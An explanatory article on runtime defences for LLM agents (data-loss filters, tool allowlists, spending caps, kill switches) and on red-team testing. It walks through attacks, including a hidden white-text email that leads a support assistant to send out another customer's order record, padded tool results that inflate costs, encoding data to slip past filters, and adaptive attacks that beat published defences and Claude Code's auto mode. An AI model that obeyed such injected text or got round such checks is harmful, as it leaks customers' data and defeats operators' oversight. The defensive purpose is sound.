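# Runtime defence in depth for LLM applications: data filtering, tool allowlists, cost budgets and kill switches

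## What an LLM application is, and the four controls around it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time, by predicting what is likely to come next. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the reply, often to take an action such as looking up a record, sending a message or paying out money. This design has two well-known weaknesses. Outsiders may be able to steer the application by getting text to the model, and they may be able to make it run up a large bill. Operators test for both before release, but testing does not find everything, so they add runtime controls, which are checks or limits outside the model that apply while the application is running. Four common controls are a filter on outgoing data, a list of permitted tools, a spending limit and an emergency stop. Security engineers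 call the use of several such layers defence in depth, because an attack that gets past one layer may still fail at the next.

### Prompts, tokens and tool calls

The prompt is the text that goes to the model. The host, the operator's own code around the model, assembles it from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, descriptions of the available tools, and any documents or earlier messages the task needs. The prompt has to fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can work with at once. *Context windows*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives a size of up to one million tokens for the company's current models. Tool definitions, tool results and the model's reply all count toward that limit.

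Models process text in units called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Input and output are priced separately, and output includes any hidden reasoning the model produces before its visible answer. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, so it costs about half a cent as input.

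A model cannot send an email or query a database. It "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*. What it can do is produce a tool call: a structured request with, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, an identifier, the name of a tool and the arguments for it. The host does the rest, in a loop:

1. The host sends the prompt and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call.
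3. The host carries out the call.
4. The host sends a new prompt, which contains the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies with a final answer.

An agent is an application in which the model chooses tool calls in this way until a task is done. In step 4, the earlier text goes to the model again, and the provider charges for it again.

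A shop might run a support assistant of this kind. It reads customers' emails as they arrive and has four tools. `search_help` looks up articles in a help centre, `read_order` fetches an order with the buyer's name, address and purchases, `send_email` sends a message, and `issue_refund` pays money back. No employee approves each step. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the model calls `search_help` for the returns policy, `read_order` for the order and `send_email` for the reply, and then finishes. If the first prompt has 3,000 tokens and each round adds 600, the four model calls take in 15,600 tokens. With 150 tokens of output per call, the whole job costs just under four cents at the Sonnet 5.5 price.

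### A hostile email

An attacker then writes to the same address. The email opens with an ordinary complaint about a late parcel. Below it, the attacker has added an instruction in white text on a white background: to verify the account, first fetch order 20417 and email the full record to the address given here. Order 20417 belongs to someone else.

The host puts the email into the prompt, as it does with every email. The model may ignore the hidden paragraph; how often depends on the model and the attacker's skill. If the model follows it, its next reply is a `read_order` call for order 20417. The host runs the call, and a stranger's name and address enter the context window. The model then replies with a `send_email` call with the record in the body, and the host runs that too. This is exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it. The attacker did not have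 to break into any system, because the shop had set the assistant up to make both calls. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), one property that sets agents apart from plain chatbots is that authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when none is harmful alone.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or, here, an email. The obvious remedy would be to have the model treat the email as information and never as an order. Developers largely fixed a similar flaw in databases, SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. They used parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never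 interprets the text as a command.

No equivalent exists for language models. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model doesn't distinguish internally between data and instructions and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe the same problem as a lack of privilege isolation. Trusted instructions and untrusted tool results share one context, separated only by textual markers, and the model processes everything as a single sequence, so hostile text can imitate trusted text. Developers can label the email as untrusted, and model makers can train models to give the system prompt priority. Both measures make a successful attack less likely, but David C thinks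 prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

David C proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which the programmer Norm Hardy tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to it, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to keep the two apart.

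The support assistant is in the compiler's position. The shop has given it the authority to read any order and write to any address, and it uses that authority on text from anyone who sends an email. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would then have used the customer's own permission to write the customer's output, and the request would have failed. David C argues that a language model, by contrast, is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume some confusion and limit its consequences. His article also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

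Applied strictly, the rule would take `issue_refund` away from the shop's assistant, because customers cannot refund themselves. Most shops would want a compromise. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes one from ordinary customer service, where a company expects people to mislead its staff sometimes, so it uses separate systems to cap the refunds any one customer can get.

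### A help page with no end

The other attack needs no private data. Suppose an outside company runs the help centre behind `search_help`, and an attacker controls the results it returns. The assistant looks up the returns policy for an honest customer. The tool returns a plausible article padded with irrelevant text, with a note that the relevant terms are on the next page. The model calls `search_help` again for page two, which ends with a pointer to page three.

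*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack. The attacker it describes changes only the content of the tool's results, which the host keeps in the conversation and pays for again at each later step. The tool's name, address and description stay the same, and the attacker has no access to the host. A padded page of 25,000 tokens that the model reads once and then carries through twenty more calls costs $1.05 at Sonnet 5.5's full input price. Anthropic's discount for repeated input can reduce this to about 11 cents, which is still three times the cost of the whole kettle case.

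Cost amplification means making an application use far more paid computation than its task needs. Security researchers call this denial of wallet when the aim is to run up the victim's bill or exhaust the victim's budget. If the shop has no spending limit, it gets a large invoice. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the shop does set a limit, the attacker can use up the allowance and leave the customer's task unfinished.

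Such an attack is easy to miss because the customer may well still get the right answer. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), which tests attacks through chains of tool calls, reports that task success stayed high while costs multiplied, so checking only the final answer would not reveal the attack. The tool result can even be true. In one experiment in *OverServe* (2026), a tool reported truthfully on a background process that kept changing, and the agent went on checking it until it reached its 40-turn limit.

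Security teams often classify these risks by the Top 10 for LLM Applications, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that writes security guidance. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August. Prompt injection ranks first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, such as letting an assistant email any address. Unbounded consumption ranks sixth and covers the endless help page. The previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, lists denial of wallet among its attack scenarios. The ranking has some evidence behind it, since OWASP's September 2026 announcement describes a comparison of expert opinion with thousands of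 real incidents. OWASP has a separate list for agents, which Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* dates to December 2025.

### Where the four controls sit

Everything the support assistant does passes through the host, so the host is the natural place for controls. The table shows one email's path through the loop.

| Point on the path | Control | What the host checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before each model call and each tool call | Kill switch | Whether an operator has stopped the application, or the part of it that this step needs |
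| Before each model call | Cost budget | Tokens, calls or money used so far, against a limit for the request, session, user or organisation |
| After the model produces a tool call, before the host runs it | Tool allowlist | The tool's name, its arguments and the destination; the host refuses anything not on the list |
| Just before data leaves the application | DLP filter | The content of the outgoing message; the filter blocks or redacts sensitive data |

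DLP stands for data loss prevention, an older term from office security. An allowlist can be just four tool names, but that would not have stopped the hostile email, because the attack used only permitted tools. Aalto University's course text *Defending LLM Systems* advises developers to also check that the arguments are allowed for the current user and task. The shop could, for example, limit `read_order` to orders of the customer who wrote in. Zhang and colleagues note that approving a tool does not limit what its results cost. The host needs the budget for that. A person operates the kill switch, unlike the other three controls. Its setting has to be stored outside the released code so that the assistant can be stopped without a deployment, which means building and releasing a new version.

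Some tools bypass this arrangement. Anthropic runs its web search and web fetch tools on its own servers, where a single request from the host can trigger several searches before a reply comes back. The host cannot inspect each call beforehand, so it has to rely on settings it sends with the request, such as a maximum length for fetched pages.

A check can be fixed code or another model. Fixed code compares values. If refunds above $50 need an employee, the host compares two numbers, and no wording in an email changes the result. A second model reads text and judges, for instance, whether an email contains a hidden instruction or a reply discloses another customer's address. It can recognise phrasings that no programmer foresaw, but the attacker's words may mislead it as they misled the first model, and it adds tokens to the bill.

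David C advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that use fixed code instead of a model, but the same article warns against filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the attack endlessly. Fixed code works well when the thing to check has a definite form, such as an amount, a tool name, an address or a token count, so it suits the budget, the allowlist and the kill switch. Private data is harder for the DLP filter to detect because it can appear in free text in many forms.

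Strict checks also have drawbacks. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection, from text filters to monitors on the agent's actions, and none combined strong protection with usefulness and speed. The monitors could enforce firm limits on actions, but they often increased computation, to as much as three times the baseline, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

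### Testing before release, control at runtime

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means attacking one's own system to find its failures. The shop's developers might send several hundred hostile emails to a copy of the assistant, then change the prompt, model or tools based on the results. They learn from the tests how one version of the assistant responded to the attacks that someone thought to try. A runtime control, by contrast, acts on every live request. The $50 rule applies even to an email that no tester imagined, but it does not stop the assistant from leaking an address.

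Testing and runtime controls also act at different times. The help centre can pass every test in March and return padded pages in June without any change to the shop's code, and only a control running in June can respond. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, said in the September announcement that security should be built on the assumption that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", with enforceable controls around what it can access and do. Those controls still need testing, because they are software and can have faults. A developer who never sends the assistant a $51 refund request does not know whether the refund limit works.

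## Red-team tests: what they measure and what they leave open

An injection test consists of scenarios, each with an ordinary task for the agent, a set of tools, a place where the attacker's text comes in, and an outcome that counts as success for the attacker. For the shop's support assistant, the task could be to answer an emailed complaint about a late parcel. The attacker writes the email, and the attack succeeds if the assistant sends the record of order 20417 to an outside address. Testers run the scenario in a copy of the system with invented customers. They repeat it several times because the model's output is partly random, so it may ignore a hidden instruction in one run and follow it in the next.

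Testers then need a way to judge each run. In this example, a few lines of code can check whether `send_email` sent the record. Vaguer goals, such as getting the assistant to give a customer bad advice, are harder to check with code, so testers often have a second model judge the reply. They should also run ordinary tasks, since an assistant that refused every email would get a perfect score against injection.

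Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The same runs can give very different rates depending on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. Suppose they run ten scenarios ten times each and see five successes. The rate per attempt is 5%, but the attacker broke 10% of the scenarios if all five successes came in one scenario, or half if they came in five different ones. An operator who expects persistent attackers also needs the rate per scenario, which published results often leave out.

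The choice of attacks matters even more. In a static test, testers run the same set of attack texts against every model or defence, which takes little work and makes results easy to compare. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and rewrites the attack until it works or the budget runs out. The phrase filters that David C warns against would do very well in a static test built from the phrases they block, but an adaptive attacker would get past them on the second try.

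### Attackers who know the defence

In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much this difference matters. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took twelve published defences and attacked each with methods fitted to it. The paper later appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The researchers used four kinds of attack:

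- Gradient descent uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to a text make the reply the attacker wants more likely.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model writes attempts, receives a reward for the better ones and improves with practice.
- A search program keeps a pool of attack texts and repeatedly varies the most promising ones.
- Human red-teamers write attacks by hand, in this case as a competition.

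Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the twelve defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had a reported rate of 2% on the static benchmark AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96% in the same setting. The researchers also tested four detectors, which are separate models that scan text for signs of an attack. Three let through more than 90% of the search attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office instructions, such as a company policy about logging calendar changes, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of legitimate mail.

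MELON, another of the twelve defences, was easier to break when the attacker knew how it worked. It runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON treats the calls as the product of an injection in those results. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know this design. An attacker with full knowledge of it could write injections that took effect only in the first run, which raised the success rate to 95%.

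These attackers had some advantages that a stranger emailing a shop would lack. The search attack on the detectors, for example, received the detector's confidence score after every try. The human results partly offset this concern, because people succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated, even with limited information about the system. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the human red-teamers collectively succeeded 100% of the time and the search attack 69%. The human figure counts a case as a success if any participant succeeded, so a lone attacker would probably do worse.

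Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is robust. They see some practical value in detectors, which are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. They warn that attacks can fool the models used as judges, so testers should use code to check whether an attack succeeded wherever the goal allows it.

### The developers' figures

The models in those experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones much harder against injection. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, an attacking model that, as The Decoder explains, trains against defending models while both improve. In OpenAI's comparison on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red produced a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%, whereas Nasr and colleagues had found human red-teamers more successful than automated attacks. GPT-Red also attacked an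 AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it changed prices and cancelled other customers' orders.

OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two of its models, on October 7. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injection attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 2.87% of the indirect attacks worked. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* puts the figure for Luna, the model for free users, at 95.80% and says the tests used GPT-Red. OpenAI therefore tested its models against the type of attacker it had trained them to resist, and a different attacker might do better.

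Two months earlier, the indirect attacks had succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The results suggest that Sol improved and Luna got worse, but only if OpenAI used the same attacks both times. A stronger GPT-Red in the later tests could make a better model look worse.

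Anthropic's figures are lower, but they don't establish whether Claude Fable 5 resists injection better than GPT-6 Sol, because the tasks, the attackers and the number of attempts all differ. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Such figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced a successor in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later. A shop that moves its assistant to one of the new models should not assume the old rate still applies.

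An outside benchmark makes comparison easier. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing and protective filters for AI systems, runs the Agent Red Teaming benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The benchmark covers 19 scenarios and gives results for different numbers of attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, reports that single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview and that the rate was still near zero after 100 attempts. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, which makes a low rate more convincing than one from the model's own developer, although the results still reach the public through Anthropic's documents.

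Results also depend heavily on what the agent does. VentureBeat reports two tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The programmer Simon Willison describes a public challenge in which people emailed an agent running the same model and tried to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. That is encouraging for an email assistant like the shop's, and Willison thinks the developers' training makes attacks much harder. He would still not recommend a production system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

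### Many tries

A low rate per attempt is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of 2.87%, the chance of at least one failure in 24 tries is 1 − 0.9713^24, or about 50%. The table also shows a hypothetical model that fails a tenth as often.

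| Independent tries | Chance of at least one success at 2.87% per try | At 0.287% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 25% | 2.8% |
| 24 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 95% | 25% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 94% |

If each attack email is one-tenth as likely to succeed against a better model, the attacker has to send about ten times as many for the same chance of success, which may take only minutes with a script.

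Real tries are not independent, however. Many share the same strengths and weaknesses, so an attack that has failed fifty times will probably fail again. Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% success rate per try. If the tries had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% by the eighth try, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200 tries. A likely reason is that 17.8% is an average over easy and hard scenarios. If an attack always worked in one scenario out of five and never in the other four, its average rate would be 20%, and repeating it would never raise the share of broken scenarios above 20%.

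Attackers also learn from failed attempts, which has the opposite effect. Someone who sees that the assistant answered the complaint but ignored the hidden paragraph can write a better one. The first try may therefore be the weakest, in which case a formula based on its success rate would underestimate the danger. For these reasons, success rates measured after 1, 10 and 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts are more useful to an operator than any calculation from a single number. With extra safeguards, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 tries fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, which would still leave the shop with a serious problem.

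### Zero in 720, then three in five

In August 2026, two tests of Claude Code gave opposite impressions. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads files and web pages and runs commands on a developer's computer. It can ask the user to approve individual commands, but users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews each tool call instead and separates risky actions from safe ones. Other checks scan tool results for hidden instructions. Auto mode is thus a runtime control, and it became the default on most of Anthropic's subscription plans on August 14.

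Anthropic had good evidence that the classifier was better than tired humans at catching dangerous commands. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. They also got worse as a session went on, catching only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

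Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test models against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see in advance, and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent with a similar automatic reviewer, 5.83% succeeded.

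The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the rate were *p* and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no success would be (1 − *p*)^720. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.42%, so the rate is below about 0.42%, or one in 240, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of attempts, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same limit. But the 720 attempts were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios. If repeats of a scenario nearly always end the same way, the test has only about 72 independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 4%.

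Either limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. The newer models had not seen these attacks, but nobody had adapted the attacks to them or to auto mode. The test also shows little about what auto mode itself contributed. With all permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about two successes if three models faced 720 attempts each, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to block.

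The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built an attack specifically for Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. His *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (published as wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes how an ordinary request to summarise a website ended with his code running on the user's machine. The attack succeeded 60 to 80% of the time, though he notes that the sample was small. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts for the three versions of the attack: three, three and four successes in five runs each. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, and even 15% is far above the limit from the earlier test.

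The two results are compatible because they concern different attacks. Rehberger's attack may not count as prompt injection. Willison (2026) passes on a reader's observation that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The attacker had arranged the surroundings so that the model's own reasonable decisions led to harm. A test made up of injected instructions could miss this kind of attack, however many times the testers ran it.

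Rehberger advises running agents in an isolated environment and monitoring them, whether or not auto mode is on. Willison agrees and repeats his advice to restrict network access and keep passwords and keys out of the agent's reach. These measures limit what even unforeseen attacks can do. In a few runs of the trial, the model noticed the hostile program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command. A safety check that blocks repairs along with attacks can make an incident worse, so operators should test it on repairs too.

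### From tests to controls and back

As models get better at ignoring hostile text, testers learn less about the controls behind the model from testing the whole application. If the support assistant follows one hostile email in a thousand, a tester who sends a thousand will test the tool allowlist with roughly one bad call. Testers can instead replace the model with a short script that simulates a fully hijacked one. The script sends the host the most harmful requests they can think of, such as looking up another customer's order or emailing an unknown address, and the host should refuse every time. The same script can keep making calls while staff rehearse an emergency stop. The section on tool allowlists covers tests in which attackers adapt to the policy itself.

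Tests also help to set thresholds. Most DLP filters that look for private data in free text give a score, and someone has to decide which score blocks a message. The shop can run the filter on a few hundred ordinary replies and a few hundred containing another customer's details, then count the missed leaks and false alarms at each threshold. Claude Code's auto mode instead has a threshold for the number of blocks, and goes back to asking the user after three in a row or twenty in a session. An operator choosing such numbers would want to know how many blocks a normal job causes.

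Runtime limits can make a measured failure rate more tolerable by reducing the number of attempts an attacker gets. If the shop stops processing a sender's emails after five suspicious ones, an attacker with a 2.87% chance per email has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 95% over a hundred emails. Attackers can easily create new email addresses, so the shop also needs a limit across all senders.

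Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shows how testers can improve a control and check that the improvement is real. Over two weeks, Anthropic reports, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and passed on the ones that auto mode missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, because a classifier that had merely learned the first set would still have done well on that set. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Since Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points, the miss rate on everyday traffic could be quite different.

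Once an application is in use, staff can turn blocked actions into new tests. Inside Anthropic, auto mode once stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed, with no attacker involved. A tester can recreate this by making the upload fail in a copy of the system, and can rerun the test whenever the model or the rules change. Staff need to sort the blocks first, because some will be false alarms. Those belong in the set of ordinary tasks that the control should allow. Staff also need to remove customers' data before storing anything as a test.

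A log of blocked actions contains only what the control caught, so operators should also examine some of the permitted traffic. Anthropic did this for sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to it. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and in 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did. The 2.4% are the more useful cases for the people who maintain the classifier, because each is a harmful action that it let through.

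## Reasoning from the design: which control stops which attack

An operator can work out from an application's design where each control would interrupt an attack, without running one. Test results go out of date with every new model, but the order of events in an attack changes little. Hostile text enters the application, the model follows its instructions, the host carries out a tool call, and then data leaves or the bill grows.

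### The attack as a chain

For the email that asks for order 20417, the chain has four steps:

1. The email enters the prompt. None of the four controls filters it out, because the support assistant has to read what customers send.
2. The model follows the hidden instruction. Training and careful prompts make this less likely, but the host has no way to forbid it.
3. The model asks for the order with `read_order`. A tool allowlist that checks arguments can refuse, since the order belongs to someone else.
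4. The model tries to send the record out with `send_email`. The allowlist can refuse the address, and the DLP filter can recognise a customer's details in the text.

An operator who already knew about the attack could use the kill switch before any model or tool call. The cost budget would not help, because the whole theft costs a few cents.

Limiting `read_order` to the sender's own orders stops this attack before the assistant reads another customer's record. Allowing the assistant to reply only to the person who wrote in would not prevent the theft, because that person is the attacker.

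The endless help page attack uses only `search_help`, which is on the allowlist, and its calls contain no private data for the DLP filter to find. Only the budget interrupts the chain automatically. Chu states the general point in a theorem about a seven-layer model of an agent, which says that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another.

The table sets the four controls against four kinds of harm.

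| Control | Data theft | Harmful action, such as a false refund | Runaway cost | An attack nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLP filter | Limits it: blocks data it recognises but misses data in disguise | Does nothing: a refund call need not contain private data | Does nothing: it does not count calls or tokens | Limits it only if recognisable data goes out at the end |
| Tool allowlist | Prevents it if the rules close every path from private data to an outsider; otherwise limits it | Prevents actions off the list; does nothing about misuse of permitted ones | Does nothing about repeated permitted calls | Limits it: the host still runs only permitted actions |
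| Cost budget | Limits bulk theft; does nothing about a single record | Limits how often the action can happen, if the budget counts calls | Limits it: spending stops at the budget | Limits it if the attack needs many calls or tokens |
| Kill switch | Limits it: no more data leaves after the stop, but lost data stays lost | Limits it to the actions before the stop | Limits it: the bill stops growing at the stop | Limits it once somebody notices |

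No control prevents an attack that nobody foresaw, but the allowlist is probably the most effective against one, because its rules limit what the assistant may do however the attacker manipulated the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, applies the same reasoning. One of its four layers labels untrusted text in the prompt, and the paper calls this layer the most brittle because it relies on the model following instructions about how to read its input. If the model obeys an injected instruction, the other layers still keep passwords out of its reach, block unauthorised network destinations and confine any code it runs.

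### Multiplying the layers

Assume that a hidden instruction works on the model 2% of the time, that the DLP filter misses 30% of private records, and that the allowlist leaves 10% of the paths out of the application open. If the three failures are independent, the share of attacks that get through is

0.02 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0006

or 0.06%, which is six attacks in 10,000. Independence means here that an attack that has beaten one layer is no more likely than any other to beat the next. The 30% therefore has to be the filter's miss rate for attacks that have already fooled the model, and the 10% has to hold for attacks that have beaten both.

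An attacker can change those conditions. If the hidden instruction tells the model to encode the record first, in a form that the filter never recognises, the filter's miss rate rises to 100%:

0.02 × 1 × 0.10 = 0.002

Now 0.2% of attacks get through, more than three times as many. An attacker who also finds out which path the allowlist leaves open can use it every time, because fixed code returns the same result for the same call. The rate then goes back to 2%, and neither the filter nor the allowlist lowers it.

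The 2%, 30% and 10% are invented. An operator can work out from the design which miss rates to multiply and when multiplying them is a mistake, but the real rates have to be measured, and a rate measured on one kind of traffic may be badly wrong for another. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 fixed rules for blocking dangerous agent actions. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous cases in two collections from the project that wrote them, and 53% in a collection about cloud services, which the rules did not cover.

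### Checks that fail together

Layers can also fail together without the attacker trying to defeat both. Two language models have usually learned from much the same text, so an attack that one misses is likely to get past the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, and that the overlap is larger for accurate models and for models from the same developer. A more accurate second model may therefore add less protection than its accuracy suggests. Hardening a single model doesn't add a layer either, and *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) argues that the hardened model still has a gap in its defences.

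For two checks with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of attacks that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *φ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *φ* is the correlation between their misses. At zero correlation only the product remains. Yang's main experiment measured this overlap with the fixed rules and four language models acting as judges. All of them assessed 1,119 proposed agent actions, of which 560 deserved a block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these. Independence would predict that both missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of those judges together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

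Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. If a referral to a human counts as a miss, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules plus one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. Judges from different companies showed no clear advantage, which is a little surprising given the earlier finding about shared developers. Some of the overlap comes from cases that are hard for any judge, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

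These results favour combining a model with fixed code, but the sample was too small to establish that the rules and the judges are independent, and nobody was trying to evade them. Someone who has studied the rules could word a dangerous action so that it triggers none of them.

Adding more layers does not solve the problem if some attacks defeat all of them. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed safety design for generative AI, calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact" and separates out the share of attacks, *γ*, that beat every layer through a common cause. If the layers are independent for all other attacks, the joint miss rate is

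*γ* + (1 − *γ*) × (the product of the layers' miss rates)

If 5% of attacks get past every filter for a shared reason, and each filter independently misses 30% of the rest, three filters together miss 7.6% of all attacks. Adding three more such filters lowers this to 5.1%. Six fully independent filters that each missed 30% of all attacks would together miss 0.07%.

Operators should therefore test the assembled system. In Yang's study, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) combined seven defences against jailbreaks. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, estimates based on testing each defence separately understated how many attacks would succeed. They also understated false alarms. The estimated refusal rate for harmless requests was 60%, but the combined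 defences refused 83%.

People are not a very independent layer either. In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands, of which the testers had refused only six. They would have refused about sixteen at their overall refusal rate of 13.6%.

### Fewer successes or smaller losses

The calculations so far cover how often an attack succeeds, but an operator also cares how much harm each success does. Expected loss is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. DLP filters and tool allowlists mainly lower the probability, while budgets and kill switches mainly cap the size.

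In a small experiment reported in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), limiting the number of turns did not change how injection success varied with the position of the hostile text. Of the 18 successful injections, 12 were in the first tool result the agent read. An agent has to be allowed at least one tool result, and a budget that stops it after ten steps comes too late to prevent those 12.

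A spending cap limits losses even if nobody knows the attack success rate. A shop that answers 2,000 emails a day at four cents each spends $80 on a normal day. With a daily cap of $150, it never spends more than that, whether attacks through hostile help pages succeed 1% of the time or every time. But if the shop also limits each email to 20 cents, and padded pages returned by every lookup push each email to that limit, the daily budget runs out after 750 emails and the other 1,250 go unanswered.

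For a kill switch, the size of the loss depends on time:

loss = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to stop)

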